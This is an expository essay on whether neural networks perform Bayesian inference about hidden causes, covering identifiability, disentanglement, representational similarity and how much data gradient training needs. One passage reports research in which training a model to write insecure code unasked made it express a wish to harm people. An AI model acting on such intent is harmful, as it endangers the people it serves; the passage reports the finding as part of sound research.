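# Do neural networks infer the latent structure of data? The evidence and what it means for explaining them

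## What it would mean for a neural network to infer latent structure

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions from a sample about the process that produced it, and measuring how uncertain those conclusions are. A pollster does this when they use the answers of a thousand voters to estimate opinion across a whole country, with a margin of error. A neural network is a computer model that learns from examples to turn inputs into outputs. Chatbots, translation programs and image recognisers all run on such networks. Researchers often explain these networks as if they did a harder kind of inference than the pollster's, working out the hidden causes that produced the data and predicting from those causes. That description can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may have little bearing on another.

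### Networks, training and hidden causes

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Nalisnick, Smyth and Tran (2023), in *A Brief Tour of Deep Learning from a Statistical Perspective*, use the standard example of handwritten digits: an image of 28 by 28 pixels goes in as 784 numbers, and ten probabilities come out, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start as random numbers. Training then changes them in small steps that reduce the network's average error, or loss, on a set of examples. With $\theta$ for all the weights together and $R(\theta)$ for the loss, one step is

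$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla R(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The gradient $\nabla R$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The size of the step is set by $\eta$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. A language model learns the same way to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

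This recipe does not refer to the causes of the data. A latent variable is a quantity that helped produce the data but does not appear in them. Gabrié (2019), in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*, formally describes a process that first draws a hidden value $z$ from some distribution and then draws the observation $x$ from a distribution that depends on $z$. For an image of a digit, $z$ might include the digit the writer meant and the slant of the writer's hand. Latent structure consists of the latent variables and the rules by which they produce the observations.

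A latent variable differs from a feature. Nalisnick and colleagues show that when a network learns to classify digits, units in its first layer come to respond to short edges, although no label in the training data refers to edges. An edge is a feature, a pattern in the pixels that anyone can compute from the image. The digit the writer meant is a latent variable. It is not in the pixels, and if a 4 is smudged, the image may leave it in doubt.

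Bayes' rule turns that doubt into numbers. Start with a prior $p(z)$, the probability of each hidden value before seeing anything, and multiply it by the probability of the observation under that value:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}.$$

The result is the posterior. We can then forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts under each possible hidden value, weighted by that value's posterior probability. This average is called the posterior predictive, and if the assumed model is true, no other forecast has a lower expected loss.

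### Prediction and explanation

Someone who wants good forecasts need not care what process produced the data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, built a polemic on this point. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns input variables into responses. An analyst may want to predict the responses or to learn what happens inside the box. In what Breiman called the data modelling culture, to which he assigned 98% of statisticians, the analyst assumes a particular random process for the inside, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well. Breiman put neural networks and decision trees in this second culture, where models are judged by their predictive accuracy.

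In one of Breiman's consulting projects, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. A mass spectrum records the fragments a compound breaks into when bombarded. Breiman used what chemists knew about the signs of chlorine to write 1,500 yes–no questions about spectra, and built a decision tree. The tree contained no model of how a molecule breaks apart, but it was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

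Breiman complained that when analysts in the majority culture fit a model, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find both acceptable and draw different conclusions about nature. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, read Breiman as trying to distinguish models that describe data from models of the process that generates them.

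Deep learning practice still fits Breiman's classification. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that practitioners attend to the prediction more than to the parameters. They have little choice, because many different settings of the weights give the same function and no single weight estimates anything in the world. Gelman (2019), in *Neural nets vs. regression models*, counts networks as a special case of statistical models, but one that people fit by approximate methods and judge by predictive accuracy.

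It is a little surprising, then, how often researchers describe these predictors in the language of the other culture. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model of 300 million parameters on nothing but artificial "languages". A small random program generated each training sequence, and no program ever came up twice. The only way to predict such a sequence, they argue, is to infer the program from the part already seen: "Next-token prediction is thus Bayesian inference." *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025), a study of how language models take on characters, describes them as "inferring information about the generative process underlying text". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, go a step further and apply the idea to training. If developers train a model to use archaic names for birds, they predict, this will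 raise "the LLM's credence" that the assistant character it plays lives in the 19th century. (LLM stands for large language model, and credence is a Bayesian's word for degree of belief.)

Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose, more cautiously, that a Bayesian approach may be uniquely valuable for understanding how large, opaque networks behave. Their claim is about what helps the analyst, so it could be true even if nothing inside a network resembled a posterior.

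### Two coins

A simple example shows the difference. Someone picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. An observer sees the results but not which coin was picked, so the coin's identity is the latent variable.

Suppose the tosses so far are heads, heads, tails. Coin A produces that sequence with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$, and coin B with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior for A is

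$$\frac{0.128}{0.128 + 0.032} = 0.8.$$

Averaging over the two coins, weighted by their probabilities, gives the probability of heads on the next toss as $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. This is textbook inference, with a hypothesis about the hidden cause, an update on the evidence, and a prediction that accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of coin A by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each tail divides them by 4. So the odds after any record are $4^d$, where $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, and the forecast is

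$$0.2 + 0.6 \times \frac{4^d}{1 + 4^d}.$$

Now suppose someone has a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails, and a card listing the forecast for each reading: 0.32 for −1, 0.50 for 0, 0.68 for 1, and so on. They produce the ideal forecast every time without referring to the coin itself.

| Tosses so far | Heads minus tails | Posterior for coin A | Ideal forecast of heads | Share of heads so far |
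|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Two heads | 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Two heads, one tail | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| One head, two tails | −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 20 heads, 19 tails | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The last column shows a cruder rule, which uses the fraction of heads so far as its forecast probability of heads. After heads, heads, tails, its forecast is within about 0.01 of the ideal, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the rule is Bayesian. But after 20 heads and 19 tails, it forecasts 0.51, while the ideal forecast is still 0.68.

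Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich could fairly reply that the counter rule does infer the coin. Up to a constant factor, $d$ is the logarithm of the odds for coin A, so the counter holds exactly the same information as the posterior. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything in the data that bears on the latent variable. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this point for language models. A summary of this kind is enough for the best possible prediction of the next token, and fitting recovers it only up to an invertible change, such as the change from $d$ to the posterior. On this view, the claim that the only way to predict is to infer is true, but only because anything that predicts perfectly counts as inference.

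A worse difficulty for inferring a hidden cause from good forecasts is that a process without one can produce the same data. Imagine a single trick coin whose chance of heads changes after every toss, following the card. It produces every sequence of heads and tails with exactly the same probability as the two-coin game, but it has no hidden variable. The two set-ups can't be distinguished by any number of tosses, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. The same choice arises with real text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) considers a passage that opens in a bar, which affects which words are likely much later on. A statistician can treat this effect as long-range dependence between words or as the influence of a latent context that belongs to the whole document. The paper adopts the latent context as a modelling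 decision. Breiman's complaint applies here too, because an analyst who fits a hidden-cause model to a network's predictions learns about that model but may learn nothing about the network's mechanism.

### Three readings of the assumption

The coins suggest splitting the assumption according to where the inference is supposed to happen.

**Inference in outputs** is the claim that a network's predictions match the posterior predictive, however the network arrives at them. The counter rule satisfies it completely. To test it, an experimenter needs a process whose ideal forecasts are computable and inputs on which rival rules give different forecasts, such as the record of 39 tosses. Systematic departures from the ideal forecasts count against the claim, such as a drift towards the raw share of heads as the record gets longer. So does a failure to track the prior. If coin A had been in use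 90% of the time during training, the ideal forecast after heads, heads, tails would be 0.78, and a network that still gave 0.68 would not have accounted for how often coin A was used.

Falling error is weaker evidence. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested a model on Wikipedia text in six languages, although it had never been trained on any real language. With its weights fixed throughout, its error fell from eight bits per byte, the same as guessing at random, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes of context. This shows that a network can pick up regularities from its input alone. But the falling error doesn't show how close the model comes to the ideal, because the ideal here is an average over every program that the researchers' generator could have produced, which is far too large to compute exactly.

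**Inference in representations** is the claim that a network's internal activations encode the latent variable or the posterior over it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity out of the activations. With two coins, a successful probe is weak evidence. The ideal forecast is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the posterior, so the posterior can be recovered from the output alone, and any network with perfect outputs passes the test. Adding a fair coin C makes the test more informative. An observer who rules out C and considers A and B equally likely forecasts heads at 0.5, and so does an observer certain of C, but one more head should move the first forecast to 0.68 and leave the second unchanged. A network whose activations distinguish these two states, even though its next prediction is the same for both, encodes something closer to a belief about the hidden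 cause. A stronger test is to change the activations that are thought to encode the posterior and check whether later forecasts shift by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) shows what such an experiment requires when the data look like language. The researchers had one language model write text while they pushed its activations at every token along one of eight directions. A hidden variable determined the direction as it moved around a ring of eight states. The researchers made each token depend only on the visible text and the current hidden state, so they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reader would believe at each token and compare it with the belief state of a second model, the student.

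On this reading, a network can perform very well without having a readable posterior, at least according to researchers who define a probabilistic representation more strictly than "whatever supports the right answer". Kalburge (2025) trained small networks to perform two perceptual tasks optimally, one of which was estimating a single stimulus from two noisy cues. The training signal did not require probabilities, and probabilistic representations did not emerge.

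**Inference by training** is the claim that the process of gradient training, as distinct from the trained network, acts like statistical inference from the dataset. Gabrié writes that training "is not in general interpreted as inference", and explains that this interpretation would require treating the weights as random variables, giving them a prior, and using the training data to update that prior to a posterior. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights instead of a distribution over them. Gabrié adds that the practical difference may be small, because people who compute a posterior often report only its peak, and because common techniques that keep weights small act partly like a prior.

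The coin example shows why the gap can still matter. The simplest model has one adjustable number, $p$, for the chance of heads. Trained by gradient steps on heads, heads, tails, it settles at $p = 2/3$, the value that maximizes $p^2(1-p)$. The ideal answer was 0.68, which training could not reach because nothing in the model represents the fact that only two coins exist. A larger network trained on thousands of such games could learn that fact and use it in each new game. Training would then have had to discover the rules (two coins, 80% and 20%, equal chances), while the trained network works out the variable (which coin is in use in that game). Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

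It would be evidence that training performs inference if the networks from repeated training runs matched a posterior that someone wrote down beforehand. The posterior has to come first because, after seeing the results, someone can find a prior to fit almost any outcome. Sensitivity to things a posterior ignores would be evidence against inference. For example, if coin flips are independent, heads, heads, tails gives the same posterior as tails, heads, heads. Similarly, if shuffling a training set of independent examples changes what a network learns, training is responding to more than the evidence in the data.

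Marks and colleagues offer looser evidence. Training a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, this wider effect goes away, although the code is essentially the same. They explain both results by treating each training example as evidence about the character who would give that answer. A programmer who inserts a vulnerability unasked is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is probably just following instructions. This explanation is good because it accounts for a difference that the code alone does not explain. But it gives only the direction of the change, with no calculation of how far the model's credence in a malicious character should have moved. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how complete their account is.

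### Poor compared with what?

A critic may accept any of these readings as a fair question and answer that networks infer latent structure badly. Judging this requires a standard, and at least three are in use.

The strictest standard is the ideal posterior. Gabrié describes the cleanest way to apply it, in which a "teacher" model with known settings generates the data and a "student" tries to recover them. When the student assumes the same model that the teacher used, its inference is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no method can do better on average. When the two models differ, some loss is unavoidable. Exact posteriors also usually require a sum over a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Every practical method then falls short of the ideal, so a network that does too has shown no special weakness.

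It seems fairer to compare a network with the best algorithm that runs in a reasonable time on the same data. Gradient training falls far short of that standard on some problems. In one, each string of $n$ zeros and ones is labeled by whether the number of ones at a fixed, secret set of positions is odd or even. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that undergraduate linear algebra is enough to recover the secret set from about $2n$ random examples, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of $n$. Gradient training on the same kind of examples has a vanishing chance of reaching even 51% accuracy in any feasible time, whatever the architecture.

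That essay seems to come about as close as anything in the literature to saying that networks are bad at inferential statistics, but it doesn't say so. Its verdict is "Not weak, but also not optimal", and it applies "not optimal" to language models only if their training involves problems of the same type as parity, which it leaves open. In an older candidate, a 1992 article, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that networks of the time could not cope with difficult perception problems, and that important properties had to be built in, "not learned in any statistically meaningful way". *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, which doubts that statistics alone can account for deep learning, quotes the passage as a prediction that turned out completely wrong. These researchers doubted whether general-purpose networks could learn such tasks from data at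 all, which is a different question from whether a network that performs well has inferred the causes behind its data.

The most lenient standard is Breiman's, under which a model need only predict well enough for its task. Suppose the task with the two coins is only to call the next toss, without giving probabilities. The best policy is then to say "heads" whenever heads are ahead and "tails" whenever tails are ahead. A network trained on that task can reach the highest achievable score while discarding nearly everything in the posterior, including the difference between being one head ahead and being ten ahead. It has inferred very little compared with the ideal posterior, but its training did not reward inferring more.

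## Theory: when data can reveal latent structure at all

The two-coin game and the single trick coin produce exactly the same data, so no learner can tell which one generated it, however good its method or large its dataset. Before blaming a network for missing latent structure, we should therefore check that the data could have revealed it.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the formal definition of identifiability. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a distribution $P_\theta$ to the observations, and it is identifiable if

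$$P_{\theta_1}(x) = P_{\theta_2}(x)\ \text{for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

This is a property of the model, regardless of how it is fitted. Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or above. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20 both give 69% heads. Even endless tosses would reveal only the ratio, not the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

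### Two variables and a rotation

Imagine a dataset of images, each showing a grey square. The program that painted them drew two independent numbers from the standard normal distribution for each image, $z_1$ for the square's size and $z_2$ for its brightness, both measured from the average. Now turn the pair through 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

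The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances and areas, so $u^2+v^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2$ and the density of the new pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2}$. Therefore $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normal variables.

A second program could therefore draw $u$ and $v$ first, rotate them back by 45 degrees to get a size and a brightness, and paint the same square. Both programs produce every image with the same probability. For a square one unit larger and one unit brighter than average, the first program's latent variables are (1, 1) and the second's are (0, 1.41). Someone who could change one variable inside the program could tell which program it was, because changing $u$ alters both size and brightness, but the images alone don't show the effect of such a change.

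A network that encodes $u$ and $v$ loses no information, because a linear formula recovers size and brightness from them. A probe for size would therefore succeed, but a researcher who looked for a single unit that tracks size would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network had missed it. The network's predictions are also no worse, since both programs imply the same ones. The data here do not determine the choice of coordinates.

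This symmetry is specific to the normal distribution. If size and brightness were uniform instead, the points $(z_1, z_2)$ would fill a square and the rotated points a diamond. Then $u$ and $v$ would no longer be independent, because $v$ has to be zero when $u$ is at its extreme. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover variables that have been mixed linearly. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to normal than its parts, so ICA searches for the combinations that are furthest from normal. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that for linear mixtures of non-normal variables this recovers the originals, apart from their order, scale and sign.

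### When the mixing is nonlinear

Pixels depend nonlinearly on the causes of an image, and the guarantee does not hold for nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function is unrestricted. The reason lies in a construction that Darmois published in 1952. If the observed variables are people's height and weight, for example, we can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together also determine weight. The pair therefore qualifies as a set of independent hidden causes for the data, and so does weight paired with a percentile for height. Independence alone cannot rule out any observed variable as one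 of the hidden ones, which Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call "the absurd case".

Machine-learning researchers met the same obstacle under the name of disentanglement. A disentangled representation gives each factor of variation, such as an object's size, position or colour, its own coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone. For any two or more independent latent variables $z$ with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. A generator that starts from $f(z)$ can produce exactly the same images as one that starts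 from $z$, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one generator is entangled with respect to the other. Even infinite data would not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real ones may have structure that a suitable inductive bias (a preference among solutions that fit equally well) could exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether existing methods had such a bias. They used six versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers and a second rebuilds the image from them. Training also pulls the numbers towards independent standard normal variables, so the rotation problem applies. They trained each version at six strengths of its extra penalty, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of simple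 shapes, cars and toys. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in all, on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A good run with a bad setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting. The researchers found no way to identify the good runs without labels. When they applied settings that had scored well on one dataset to another, using the same measure, the resulting model scored at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59% of the time.

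This dependence on the seed is expected if the data do not determine the coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the networks failed to learn about the shapes. The scores are higher when a network's coordinates line up with the factors the dataset's designers had in mind, so a network could score badly while keeping all the information. On some datasets, classifiers recovered the true factors less accurately from low-scoring representations, but Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether entanglement or missing information was responsible.

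### What extra information buys

Now suppose the program paints its squares in two sessions, and the learner is told which session each image comes from. In the first session, size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1. In the second, the variances are swapped. Size and brightness stay uncorrelated in both. The rotated pair has a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ in the first session and −1.5 in the second, so a learner that requires independence within each session can rule it out.

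Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a theorem for nonlinear mixing. The learner must observe an extra variable, such as a class label or a time segment. Given its value, the latent variables must be independent of one another, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. With $n$ latent variables and $k$ changing statistics for each, the proof needs $nk+1$ suitable values of the extra variable, so five latent variables whose means and variances both change need eleven. Different latent values must also produce different observations, apart from noise. Under these and some milder technical conditions, a model that fits the data perfectly recovers the latent variables up to a linear mixture and a separate transformation of each one. In most cases the linear mixture reduces to a change of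 order, but if the variables are normally distributed and only their means change, the rotation problem remains.

In their simulations, the researchers generated five hidden signals in 40 segments, mixed them with a neural network, and trained a VAE that received the segment labels as extra information. Its estimates had a mean correlation of more than 0.95 with the true signals. They also trained an ordinary VAE with the same architecture but without the labels or the assumption about how the signals varied with them. It failed, as did two of the methods that Locatello and colleagues had tested. This suggests that the failures came from missing information rather than from a weakness of neural networks at inference.

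The theorem does not extend to discrete data such as text. The published version also covered discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew that part after finding an error in its proof. They still report simulations suggesting that recovery is possible with discrete data.

The order of events in time can also supply the missing constraints. If two hidden signals are independent, each is independent of the other's past as well as its present, and a false solution would have to satisfy all of these conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that these conditions make signals identifiable, again up to a transformation of each signal, when the signals depend strongly enough on their own past.

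Contrastive learning uses such side information through a classification task. In one form, the network receives an observation and must pick the time segment it came from. With unlimited data, the network can do this as well as possible only by learning how each hidden signal's distribution differs between segments, which is enough to recover the signals under the right conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a related result for the form common in image training, where a network learns to pick an image's partner out of many unrelated images. The network recovers the latent variables up to a rotation, assuming that the latent values cover a sphere evenly and that partners lie close together on it in a specified way.

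Such guarantees depend on the task being hard enough. Khemakhem and colleagues made a dataset in which the mean of one variable shifted so much between segments that the segment could be identified from that variable alone. The contrastive network classified the segments very accurately without separating the hidden signals. The latent structure was identifiable from the data, but the task did not require the network to find it.

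### Do equal predictions mean equal representations?

All these theorems concern the process that made the data. Another line of work starts from the network, and asks whether two networks that make the same predictions must also represent their inputs in the same way. For the last layer of many networks, including most language models, the answer is yes, up to a linear map. Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out a version of the argument. Such a network turns a context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$, and predicts with

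$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Choose a reference token $y_0$. The logarithm of $p(y\mid x)/p(y_0\mid x)$ is $f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$. If a second network with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ makes identical predictions, these log-ratios are equal for every token. Collect the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ for enough tokens as the columns of a matrix $L$, and do the same for $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if $L$ has an inverse,

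$$f(x) = (L^{\top})^{-1} L'^{\top} f'(x).$$

The main requirement, called diversity, is that the vectors span the whole space. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and its vectors have only hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When this condition holds, a linear probe can read the same information from the last layer of either network.

The result relates the last layer to the network's own predictions, not to hidden causes. If a network meets the diversity condition, two contexts with the same next-token forecast have the same last-layer vector. In the game with a fair third coin, C, giving coins A and B equal probability leads to the same forecast as being certain of C, so the last layer cannot distinguish these two beliefs. Any difference would have to be in earlier layers, where, as Nielsen and colleagues note, identifiability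 is still an open problem.

Real networks never make identical predictions. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using one model's forecasts when the other's are the true probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can come arbitrarily close on this measure while their representations stay far from linearly related. In their construction, each input's vector points mostly in the direction of the token that the model rates most likely. The second model rates the same tokens most likely but shuffles which direction belongs to which token. As the token vectors grow longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the same tokens and differ only in the small probabilities they give to the others. In one series of such pairs, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0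 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

They saw something similar when they trained two image classifiers on the same photographs. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other it lay between cars and horses. The networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and a linear similarity of 0.55, but the divergence between their predictions was large, about 1.1. Networks with similar losses can therefore differ internally, but this comparison doesn't show how often that happens when their predictions are also nearly equal. In a separate test on artificial data, the predictions and representations of wider networks varied less between runs. Training may therefore favour some solutions over others that the theory treats as equivalent.

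A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that if two models' logits are close enough, their last layers must be close to linearly related. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and comparing them counts a mistake about a very unlikely token as much as one about a likely token. A small KL divergence also guarantees a near-linear relation if no probability falls below some floor $\tau$, but the squared logit distance can then be as large as $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor more than 23 million. Language models train on a KL-type loss, so in practice a low loss gives almost no guarantee of this kind.

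The paper also shows that a network trained to imitate another can fail to learn information the other encodes. In its experiments, "teacher" networks were trained on generated images of birds labelled by species and by an attribute such as crest colour, and "student" networks then learned to imitate the teachers' output probabilities. Students trained on KL divergence identified species at least as well as their teachers, but a linear probe recovered the attribute from them only slightly more often than the 3% expected from guessing. The probe did much better on students trained to match logits, and with one version of the logit loss its accuracy came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teachers. However, the logit-trained students ended up closer to the teachers even in KL divergence, so the comparison does not quite hold the quality of imitation fixed, and some of the difference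 may come from how well each loss trains.

### What prediction forces a network to keep

In computational mechanics, a theory of prediction with roots in physics, a history is the sequence of observations so far. Two histories are predictively equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. An optimal predictor must be in different states after histories that are not equivalent. If it were in the same state after both, it would respond to the same continuation in the same way, and at least one of its forecasts would be wrong. It can use the same state for equivalent histories without losing accuracy, now or later, because they remain equivalent when the same observations follow both.

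In the game with two coins, the equivalence classes are the values of the counter, so a perfect predictor doesn't need to remember the number of tosses or their order. The order would matter if, after each toss, the dealer secretly swapped one coin for the other with probability 0.1, because the last toss would then give more information about the current coin than the first.

| Tosses so far | Coin never changes: belief in coin A | Forecast of heads | Coin may be swapped: belief in coin A | Forecast of heads |
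|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The beliefs for the second game come from a rule that Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, state for any process with a finite set of hidden states. For each observation $x$, let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ hold the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from one hidden state to another. Starting from a row of prior probabilities $\pi$, the belief state after $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

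$$b = \frac{\pi\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}}{\pi\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}\, \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. For a first toss of heads in the swapping game, the numerator is (0.37, 0.13) and the belief is (0.74, 0.26). The belief state determines the probability of every possible future, which makes it a sufficient statistic. This is why a theory of optimal prediction ends up with posteriors over hidden states even though it began with nothing but histories and futures.

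A recurrent network must represent the whole distribution over futures to minimise its next-token loss, because it reads one token at a time and cannot recover anything its current state omits. Piotrowski and colleagues take the theory to mean that the same holds for a transformer (the design behind most language models), but a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens whenever it makes a forecast. At each position it strictly needs only the forecast for the next token, and it could work out the rest later from the original text, so optimal prediction alone does not require it to represent the whole distribution. Building belief states as it goes may still help, since recomputing everything may be hard in a limited number of layers, and experiments have found belief states inside small transformers.

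Prediction also doesn't always require beliefs about every hidden variable. If coin A came in a red and a blue version with the same bias, the colour would be part of the latent structure but wouldn't affect any sequence of tosses, so a perfect predictor could ignore it. The predictor could also track the counter instead of the posterior, or treat the game as a single trick coin, since these distinguish the same histories. Under the theory, however, a perfect recurrent predictor cannot merge histories that give the same predictions for the next step but different ones for later steps, though a network trained on the board game Othello seems to confuse boards that share the same legal next moves.

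All of this holds for perfect prediction, and a network that predicts slightly less well is less constrained. Suppose a latent variable affects the prediction of one token in a million, and ignoring it adds one nat (the natural unit of log-loss) to the loss on each of those tokens. The average loss then rises by a millionth of a nat per token. A language model could come that close to the best possible loss without representing the variable at all, even if the data identify it perfectly and the answer to a later question depends on it.

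## Theory: how much data and computation gradient training needs

Even if the data are enough to identify a latent structure, a learner still has to find it. When theorists know exactly what that structure is, they can calculate how many examples and how much computation gradient training needs to find it.

They usually use the teacher–student set-up that Gabrié describes. The teacher, often a small network, labels random inputs, and the student is a network that trains on them. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024), for example, each input consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and the teacher computes the label from one or a few weighted sums of them. The student has found the structure to the extent that its weights line up with the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay the same from example to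 example, so they belong to the rules behind the data, like the biases of the two coins. These results therefore bear on inference by training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such models to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to solve and gives intuition about larger systems.

### Three bits in a thousand

Sparse parity is the same odd-or-even problem with only a few secret positions. With 1,000 random bits per input and three secret positions, there are $1000 \times 999 \times 998 / 6$, or about 166 million, possible sets of positions. Each noiseless example rules out about half of the wrong sets. Since $2^{28}$ is about 268 million, roughly 28 examples carry enough information to find the right one. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is below 1 in 6,000, so a Bayesian who began with equal probabilities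 for all the sets would be almost certain of the answer.

Gradient training needs far more, because a partly correct guess predicts the label no better than chance. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the label is the product $x_1x_2x_3$ of the secret bits (up to a fixed sign). A network that has found two of them and guesses $x_1x_2$ is right only when $x_3 = 1$, which is half the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that the product of the bits at any set of positions except the correct one has zero correlation with the label.

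The gradient still carries a faint signal about the secret bits because neurons are nonlinear. Take a neuron that fires when the sum of its inputs is positive. The gradient for its weight on bit $i$ depends on the average of $y\,x_i$ over the examples where it fires, where $y$ is the label. If bit $i$ is one of the $k$ secret bits, $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other $k-1$ secret bits. Otherwise it is a product of $k+1$ bits. Whether the neuron fires is more strongly correlated with short products than with long ones, so the secret bits get slightly larger gradients. With $n$ bits in total, the difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Averaging over $N$ examples leaves a random error of about $1/\sqrt N$, so detecting the difference takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples.

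Barak and colleagues' proof for this kind of network covers even values of $k$. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need about $n^{k-1}$ steps for every $k \geq 2$ when each step uses a fresh example. For three bits in 1,000, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, although 28 would be enough in principle. Training on this problem therefore does not resemble updating a posterior.

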